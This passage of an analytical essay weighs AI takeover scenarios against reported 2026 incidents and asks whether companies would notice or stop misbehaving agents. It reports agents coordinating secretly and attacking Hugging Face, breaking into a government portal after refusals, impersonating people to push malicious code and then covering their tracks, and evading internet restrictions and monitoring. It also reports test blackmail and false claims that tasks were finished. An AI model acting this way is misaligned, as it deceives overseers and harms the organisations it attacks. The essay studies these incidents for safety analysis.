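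Cotra's assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is much more alarming. Compared with the cheating developers had reported six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control how it builds AI. Customers play little part in this route, which resembles *AI 2027* more than Christiano's story. A reader suggested a simpler explanation for the incident, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and hidden information useful. This explanation fits most of what they did, but it is only partly reassuring because agents in companies also try hard to complete tasks.

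### One developer's test and thousands of customers

The agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, but they did so while being tested inside an AI developer. The incident therefore belongs to the second grade of evidence.

The conditions favoured cooperation among OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had started them all within a few days, on similar tasks, and let some run for days. Some had identical tasks and formed teams to work on them. They could all reach the internal service that hosted the board. Thousands of customers, by contrast, would start their agents at different times, for different purposes, and mostly keep them to short jobs. The pump maker's agent is meant to buy bearings at a low price and the supplier's agent is meant to sell them at a high one, so a trick that helps one may hurt the other.

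Even at OpenAI, most agents never joined in. If OpenAI had at least 10,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 12% of them.

The tests also ran without many of the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions it uses in its own products. But a customer that builds its own agent may write different instructions. The experiments also don't settle how an agent would respond to an invitation to join an attack. Most of the agents on the board joined an attack that others had begun, so it may matter less that few agents start attacks once those few have a place to recruit others.

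Separate companies are also less isolated from one another than they appear. Their agents exchange emails, read the same websites and use the same public code. Cotra counts at least two places on the open internet where the July agents communicated, in addition to the boards inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards. Agents in a thousand firms could use the same public page if they all had internet access and a reason to look there. The July agents usually looked because they had been set an impossible task. Customers will surely set impossible tasks too, but the bank and the pump maker are unlikely to set the same ones.

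The incident makes it more believable, in stories about customers' agents, that copies would conspire spontaneously once they can communicate freely. It gives much less support to the claim that agents working for unrelated companies would find one another and discover a common cause.

### Whether rival models would check each other

Suppose the pump maker's bank checks payments with another developer's model. A plan among the purchasing agents would then have to get past a model that has different weights and perhaps nothing to gain from their success. If the bank's model reports what it finds, the plan fails. With several developers sharing the market, most large plans would run into such a model.

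The check is weaker if rival models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and wrong answers chosen at random, they would do so a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

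Models may also judge similar models too leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Neither study shows that models have common aims, and models can make the same mistakes without planning to act together.

If three monitoring models each miss a conspiracy 20% of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, that probability rises to about 10%, so the second and third monitors add fairly little.

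The July incident provides evidence for both sides. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the records, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the review did not make clear that this was deceptive. OpenAI, however, tested a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they take effect. It found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Judging whether a single action is safe may be easier than summarizing a long record fairly. Neither result comes from testing a rival developer's model.

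Rival models might also notice a plan and ask for a share. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, Agent-4 makes a secret deal with a Chinese system that has different aims. Such a deal is worth making if each side prefers a guaranteed share to a risky fight. The July agents made a few explicit trades, such as offers to look after each other's files, but these were a very small part of their activity.

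A bargain over control of the world would be much harder to enforce than a promise to look after a file. Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs running companies would have strong reasons to share control only with AIs whose goals they were sure of, because a mistake could lose them the company's assets. Conspiring AIs from rival developers would have the same problem, and each could gain from reporting the other if humans rewarded it.

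A company could also send its agents false invitations to see which of them accept. The July agents would have been easy to fool, because for more than four days anyone able to post on their board could use any name. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

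## Whether companies would notice agents working against them

A company can try to catch its agents by sending them false invitations, but most companies would have to notice misconduct from ordinary signs, such as an odd order, a supplier's complaint or a strange log entry. In the takeover stories, these signs are missing, or everyone overlooks them, until it is too late to act.

### Misconduct in tests

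In 2025 Anthropic tested models as agents in simulated companies where they had some reason to turn on their employer. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, describes the best-known case. An assistant reads in a manager's emails that the company might shut it down, learns that the manager is having an affair, and resorts to blackmail. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do such harm, including corporate espionage. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it knew of no such case outside tests.

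Later models do better on blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blames stories about evil AI in the training text and considers the behaviour fully removed. In a follow-up study, Anthropic more cautiously claims substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and describes new cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These cases are more relevant to concealment, because a manager may never look at an altered record, whereas a blackmail victim notices as soon as the demand arrives.

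In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents real email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual machine. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe habits on to other agents.

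In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program instead, a drastic step the researcher had twice approved. It announced that it had finished, but it could no longer reach its mail and had never properly checked that the password was gone. In several cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

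For an owner who reads only the agent's reports, this has much the same effect as a lie. But the agents don't seem to have been pursuing plans of their own. They rarely acted unprompted, though they could, and usually asked people for detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues ignored the software's security recommendations, and they set out to show that such failures happen, not how often. They found the failures because they had full logs and were looking for trouble, which few owners would be doing.

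During a test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught an agent deceiving people who were not part of the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on simulated networks in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none.

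In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for an open-source project and posed as several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, a member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

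AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions, and ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The institute found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

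AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Still, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

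The maintainer could reject the code without working out who sent it. Companies have similar checks. If the pump maker's warehouse staff count the bearings that arrive, they will catch a false delivery note, whoever wrote it.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Agents from several developers also got into the systems of organizations that were not involved in the developers' tests. The attack on Hugging Face is the best known. The table covers others, along with the AISI case and an incident inside Meta.

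| Incident | Date | Discovery | Disclosure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in three organizations | From April 2026 | From 23 July | To the organizations from 27 July, to the public on 30 July | Anthropic |
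| Anthropic model in a fourth case | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| AISI's test agents | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August | AISI and the project's maintainer |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Meta's in-house agent | March 2026 | Exposure lasted about two hours | March 2026 | Not given |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The portal had refused the agent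 several times, but the agent kept looking for another way in, according to remarks by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reported by the Ukrainian news site Bzh (2026).

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed none of this. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days later, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after that. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline that evening.

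OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The agency missed the intrusion even though the agent, as far as anyone has reported, made no special effort to hide.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Slow reporting is common without AI too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covers an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 71% of them, the agency waited 50 days or more after learning of the breach to report it.

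Anthropic also found its cases by searching old records. The Hugging Face attack prompted the search, which began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Two of the three affected organizations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In one incident, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published. In another, a research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

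This first search covered 141,006 test sessions but left some out, and those contained a fourth incident from January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models therefore had little reason to hide from the organizations they attacked, which makes it more worrying that two of the organizations noticed nothing.

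Much less is public about Google. The Bzh article says only that Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also lists Meta among the developers whose models escaped from tests, but it is too vague to be strong evidence.

The Meta incident in the table happened during everyday work. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without permission. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to staff who weren't authorized to see it. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that Meta's spokesperson told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered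 a question.

The security company Manifold has compiled a larger list, with 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The true median is probably longer, because the list doesn't yet include recent incidents that companies will take months to disclose.

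### What customers have noticed

Services Australia had no connection to the agent that broke into its portal and could see only what reached its own server. A customer whose own agent is acting against it, such as the pump maker, can see much more. But that agent is allowed to use the ordering system, so a harmful order looks much like any other. A break-in is easier to recognize because the access itself is unauthorized.

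Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, acknowledges that the developers' test cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test the most advanced hacking models, but the executives he interviewed still took them as a warning.

The documented cases from ordinary use are mostly accidents that nobody could miss. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* reports that a coding agent running on Claude took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder was watching but couldn't stop it. ICAEW's article describes how the personal agent of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, began deleting her inbox in February 2026 although she had told it to ask first. She stopped it by switching off her computer, and later explained that her real inbox was so large that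 the agent had lost her original instruction.

In another case from the same article, people noticed the damage but disagreed about its cause. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon replied that someone had set permissions wrongly and that any tool, or a person, could have caused the same disruption.

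None of the agents in these three cases seems to have hidden what it was doing, so the cases show only that companies notice damage as obvious as a missing database. A purchasing agent that slightly overpaid one supplier every month would be much harder to spot, and cases like that are unlikely to make the news.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes quieter misconduct, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or reached paywalled data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but the cases are still second-grade evidence.

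Surveys suggest that customers see many problems. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, which sells security software. At 95% of their companies, an agent or other autonomous system was linked to at least one insider incident in the past year, though the figure doesn't distinguish serious incidents from trivial ones. On average, AI accounted for 28% of insider incidents, carelessness by staff and other trusted users for 43%, and deliberate abuse by such users for 29%.

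The security chiefs estimated that it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident. That is far shorter than the 54 days in the Medicare case, but the estimate cannot include incidents that were never detected. Sixty-three percent of the chiefs lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. The most common barrier to detection, which 46% named, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring.

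ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports a similar survey by the software company ServiceNow. Only 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of the agents in use, and 31% could monitor them in real time. Nearly a quarter had discovered unregistered agents.

A company's confidence is a poor guide to how well it is protected. In a survey by Harness, another software vendor, 75% of engineering teams were confident that their agents were secure from end to end. According to ITPro's *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering*, 88% of these teams reported incidents, compared with 87% of all respondents. Their confidence may be misplaced, or better-run teams may have fewer incidents but notice a larger share of them. These three vendors, like the earlier ones, gain if customers worry.

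### A thousand customers with a small chance each

Like the theft by 5,000 purchasing agents, any conspiracy across companies has to escape notice in all of them. Suppose that copies of one model misbehave at 1,000 customers, and that each customer has a 1% chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that none of them notices is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004%. If each customer's chance is only 0.1%, the result is

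0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. The protection that large numbers give therefore weakens quickly as each customer's chance gets smaller.

Independence is the doubtful assumption. Many customers will buy the same monitoring software, and if it can't detect a certain kind of misconduct for one of them, it probably can't for the rest. Say that the 1,000 customers use ten monitoring products between them, and that all the users of a product either notice or miss the misconduct together. There are then ten chances of discovery instead of a thousand. With a 1% chance for each product, the misconduct escapes everyone with probability

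0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A customer may also notice something odd and dismiss it as an ordinary error, which is usually sensible. If ordinary errors spoil 1% of an agent's orders and misconduct spoils 0.01%, a customer who blames every bad order on error is right 99% of the time. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested often claimed success after a failure, so a false report would not stand out either.

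Someone who becomes suspicious may not tell anyone outside the company. Even AI developers are unsure what to report. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other websites only after Reuters reported it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it had thought the wiki incident was similar to cases it had already shared, and that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Concerns may also go unreported within a company. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI's teams saw misaligned activity in late May and failed to raise the alarm.

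These losses multiply. Suppose that each customer has a 1% chance of seeing something odd, that one in ten of those who see it recognizes it as more than an error, and that one in ten of those reports it. Each customer's chance of raising a useful alarm is then 0.01%, and the chance that none of the 1,000 does is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Time works in the customers' favour. If the agents misbehave every week for a year, and each week gives every customer a fresh chance, the misconduct stays secret with probability

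0.9999⁵²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. A shared blind spot would spoil this result as well, since software that can't detect the misconduct in the first week probably can't detect it in the fiftieth.

### One discovery leads to others

The arithmetic leaves out the searches that follow a first discovery. Hugging Face's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found the three breached organizations and then the fourth case. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during its review and has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The pump maker could never afford such a search, but it may not need to run one if the developer can examine all its customers' agents at once.

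This counts strongly against stories in which agents steal or break in for years undetected. A single careless copy can expose the rest, because investigators then know which model to examine and what to look for. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly searching records of their own tests and training. Customers' records may be harder to search if they are stored on the customers' own systems or contracts limit what the developer can read. A developer also has a commercial reason to describe what it finds as minor.

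A more pessimistic reading of the same record is also reasonable. Services Australia and two of the organizations in Anthropic's cases hadn't noticed break-ins by agents that weren't trying especially hard to hide. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to find, and the first search missed it. If organizations miss agents like these, they would probably miss more careful ones too. Some incidents have surely gone unnoticed by everyone, so they don't appear in any list of disclosures.

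But this record, like the pump maker's 300 correct orders, is weak evidence about agents like those in Christiano's and Karnofsky's stories, which scheme but wait to act. For such agents, the 1% chance in the example is zero until the day they act, however much the developer spends on the search. Only evidence about their aims could rule them out, such as results from tests that examine a model's internal activity.

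Waiting to act makes coordination harder, though. Agents that exchange messages leave traces before they do any harm. One of AISI's test agents left public messages offering to work with other agents, and investigators later read them. Agents that send no messages avoid this risk but still have to settle on the same moment to act. A story in which thousands of copies both coordinate well and leave no trace needs more explanation than one in which they do only one of these.

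For misconduct that has already begun, a company can estimate how much it is missing. Suppose the pump maker's finance director secretly plants 20 bad orders among the agent's real ones, and the buyer catches three of them, or 15%. If the buyer also caught six bad orders that nobody had planted, there were probably about

6 / 0.15 = 40

of them, so 34 got past her. With only 20 planted orders this is a rough estimate, and it will be too low if the agent's own bad orders are harder to spot than the ones the director invented. But the pump maker would at least have a figure for its own chance of noticing, which the vendors' surveys can't provide.

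## Whether companies could stop using the agents

If the pump maker's buyer finds a run of bad orders, the company can cancel the purchasing agent's credentials in about a minute, but that stops only one agent at one company. The developer can withdraw the model from every customer, and a government can order the company or the developer to act. In a takeover story, all of these measures have to fail, or people have to decide against using them.

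| Who acts | What stops | How fast | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Its own agents | Minutes, if it knows every account they use | The customer, which has to get the work done another way |
| The developer | A model, or one customer's access to it | Hours in an emergency, months if planned | Customers, and the developer through lost sales |
| A government | Whatever its order covers | Hours if the developer obeys, far longer if a court steps in | Customers and the developer, including customers abroad |

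### Cancelling access at one company

The pump maker can stop its own agent without anyone's permission. Its IT department switches off the agent's account and cancels the refresh tokens, and the last access token soon expires. Finding everything else the agent could use is harder, such as a password a colleague lent it or an old key a supplier's website still accepts. Only about half of the security teams in ServiceNow's survey had a complete record of their agents, so many companies would probably miss something.

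If the buyer still works there, she takes over the orders the next morning and the company loses a little of her time. But cancelling an agent's credential doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and it has no effect on copies of the same model in other companies. Customers could stop a conspiracy this way only if thousands of them acted at about the same time, and they would probably need a warning from the developer or a government to do that.

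### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its best public model, from every customer at once. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter on 12 June, citing national security, that ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

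The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no practical way to check the nationality of millions of users at once, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*. The company complied the same day, although it thought the order was a mistake. It believed the government was worried about a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

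Most customers could switch to another model immediately. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), a report from the Estonian news site am.ee, says that new sessions in Anthropic's products ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Requests from customers' own software also failed, and Anthropic advised those customers to switch to its other models.

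Subscribers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 18 days without it, though at first they could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft returned gradually. The model came back with a new filter that Anthropic said might block some legitimate coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the benchmark group BridgeMind measured a fall in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9, a result that nobody has independently verified. A company that had built a process around the June version would have had to test that process again.

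The suspension is good evidence that a government and a developer can withdraw a model quickly, but poor evidence about dependence, because no company could have dismissed its staff and reorganized its work around Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's older models also kept running. The outcome might have been very different if the order had covered every Claude model after customers had relied on them for five years.

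One government's decision also cut off companies in other countries. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the pause had affected customers in the United Kingdom and raised the question of technological sovereignty. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in American export controls and says developers and customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, they could follow the next order without cutting off their American customers.

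Governments can also tell their own agencies to stop using a developer's products, but the one recent dispute over this is still in court. Anthropic and the US government were already in litigation over restrictions on agencies' use of Anthropic's technology when the Fable 5 order arrived. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 After US Security Concerns*, the proceedings have reportedly let certain agencies continue to use it. A court case can therefore delay a removal so long that nobody learns whether the agencies could manage without the product.

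### Planned withdrawals and the Cursor dispute

Developers regularly withdraw old models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes a typical case, in which OpenAI gave customers six months' notice. Programs that still call these models after the deadline get an error, and versions that customers have fine-tuned stop working on the same day. Customers can fix most programs by changing the model's name in the code, though some settings and ways of calling tools differ between the old and new models.

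The replacement can cost more. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents, and each month the model reads a billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and writes 100 million. At the prices TecAdmin lists per million tokens, this costs

1,000 × $0.25 + 100 × $2 = $450

a month. With the replacement OpenAI recommends, it costs

1,000 × $1 + 100 × $5 = $1,500.

The bill more than triples but is still far below one clerk's salary, and a cheaper model might do the job. From December 2026, Google will instead redirect requests for two retired Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's agent keeps working, but it now runs on a model that the customer may never have tested, and that model uses the customer's passwords.

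A developer can also cut off a single customer. OpenAI tried this in August 2026 with Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought it. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave notice on 28 August, stopped offering Cursor new models, and proposed to end access 76 days later, on 12 November, which was the longest notice period in the contract.

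Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three ways for Cursor's users to prepare: pay OpenAI directly and enter their own key, install OpenAI's coding agent inside Cursor, or choose another developer's model. A user's own key would not have worked for Cursor's background agents or automations, the features most like an enterprise agent fleet. But OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to a post by Cursor co-founder Michael Truell quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to keep adding computing power for Cursor's Claude users.

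OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and that the agreement includes stronger protections for how people may use the models and their outputs.

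OpenAI credits technical progress by both companies but gives few details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If the guesses are right, commercial interests outweighed a safety-related objection within about three months. But the original objection was partly about a feud between business rivals, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it thought its own model was dangerous.

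### OpenAI's pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It later stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays.

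The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, which customers' agents also depend on, so readers could easily think that those agents had stopped too.

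OpenAI's pause apparently did not extend to the agents its customers use. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that the resulting changes concerned research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes what resumed on 1 October as training and "internal inference". The pause is useful evidence for *AI 2027*, where humanity's survival depends on whether a developer stops using its own model, but it doesn't show that a developer would switch off the agents its customers pay for.

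The September incident also shows how slowly people can act on a clear alarm. The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the review began. Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, which seems to have covered this run, staff should pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

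OpenAI may also come to depend on agents to stop other agents. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and automated investigators already examine suspicious activity before people do. If OpenAI lost trust in all its capable models at once, it would have to switch off some of the models it uses for security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found another weakness, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups haven't verified this.

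### One model, many companies and one switch

A developer that hosts its model can supply it to thousands of companies without sending any of them a copy. This is how one flawed or scheming model could reach all of them, and also why Anthropic could withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The pump maker's requests to Fable 5 would have failed without anyone having to tell the company, and without the company having to find a faulty program or persuade its staff to stop.

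A developer may need other companies' cooperation to withdraw a model completely. Amazon and Google, for example, offer Claude models to their own cloud customers and set their own retirement dates for them. The developer must also still control its own systems. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and the people with the legal authority to shut it down rely on it for information. An agent that seized control of a real developer could keep the model running or replace it with another one for every customer.

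Nobody can shut down every copy of a downloadable model centrally. An open model on a company's own server is never retired, as TecAdmin notes, because the developer can't take the file back. A government that wanted to remove one would have to find everyone who holds a copy, or control the computers powerful enough to run it. A company can still delete its own copy in a minute, but other companies may keep using theirs for years.

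A downloaded model has two advantages, though. The developer can't change it overnight, so an AI that had taken over the developer couldn't use an update to turn the pump maker's agent against the company. The pump maker can also keep an older downloaded model in reserve to place simple orders, which would make it less disruptive to switch off a hosted model that becomes suspect. A reserve model from a different developer would be most useful, since models trained in the same way might have the same faults.

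### Whether anyone would choose to stop

Usually in these stories, people could stop using the agents but are unwilling to. A company that stops alone loses business to its rivals, and a country that stops alone may fall behind another. Later, once hospitals, banks and power companies rely on agents, stopping would interrupt services that people can't do without. In Christiano's story, this dependence makes recovery impossible.

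The pump maker's own accounts show why it might continue too long. Suppose that switching off its agents for a month would cost €200,000 in late orders, and that its directors see a 1% chance that the agents are part of something that would cost the company €5 million. The expected loss from continuing is

0.01 × €5,000,000 = €50,000,

so they leave the agents on. Most of the damage from a takeover would fall on everyone else and doesn't appear in the calculation. An order that applied to all companies would help, since the pump maker's rivals would deliver late as well.

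Officials may be just as reluctant. After a meeting with the Chinese president in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China, and that it would keep its lead. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and that OpenAI expected to have to pause again. Yet the Trump administration had cut off Anthropic's best models in June over what the company considered a minor flaw. Governments seem quite willing to switch off a model if they see a specific security threat and a private company bears most of the cost, but slowing a whole industry is a different decision.

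The claim that nobody would stop is therefore too strong. In 2026 one developer obeyed an order it thought was wrong, and another accepted delays to its most important work twice in three months. But the September pause and the Fable 5 suspension each lasted less than three weeks, and everyone involved expected the models to come back. Fear of losing to rivals should matter much more in a stop with no end date, which no developer has yet faced.

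### How to tell whether companies have become dependent

A company can manage without its agents' work for only so long before it has to replace it. If the company loses one model, it can survive by either installing another or having people do the work within that time. If it has to give up all capable agents, only people can replace them, and they have to take over the work within that time.

The pump maker has three weeks' supply of bearings, so *B* is 21 days. Suppose it could switch to another model in four days. While it still employs a buyer who knows the suppliers, *H* is about one day. If it dismisses her and would need 90 days to hire and train someone, it could still switch models in time, but it would run out of bearings if it had to stop using agents altogether. The customers in the 2026 cases could nearly always use another model, so those cases tested the easier condition,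 switching models. People might also have trustworthy alternatives in a takeover by copies of one model, but not in a takeover by models from several developers or one in which nobody could tell which models to trust.

*M* is the easiest of the three to measure. A company can switch one agent to another developer's model for a week and count the failures. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, argues that a company's setup isn't really portable if its instructions, tests and stored memory work only with one provider on one platform. A successful trial at one company can still mislead, because all the customers of a withdrawn model would need a replacement on the same day. Suppose that computing capacity is roughly proportional to companies' spending, of which Anthropic had 40% by Menlo Ventures' estimate. If Anthropic's models all vanished, the remaining developers would have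 to serve

100 / 60 ≈ 1.67

times as much work as before. They could absorb Cursor's 5% far more easily than that.

To measure *H*, a company has to know how many trained people it has kept and what they can do without the agents. Suppose that in a few years the pump maker's agents handle 120 orders a day, and the one remaining buyer can handle 30. Over the 12 working days of a suspension like Fable 5's, she falls behind by

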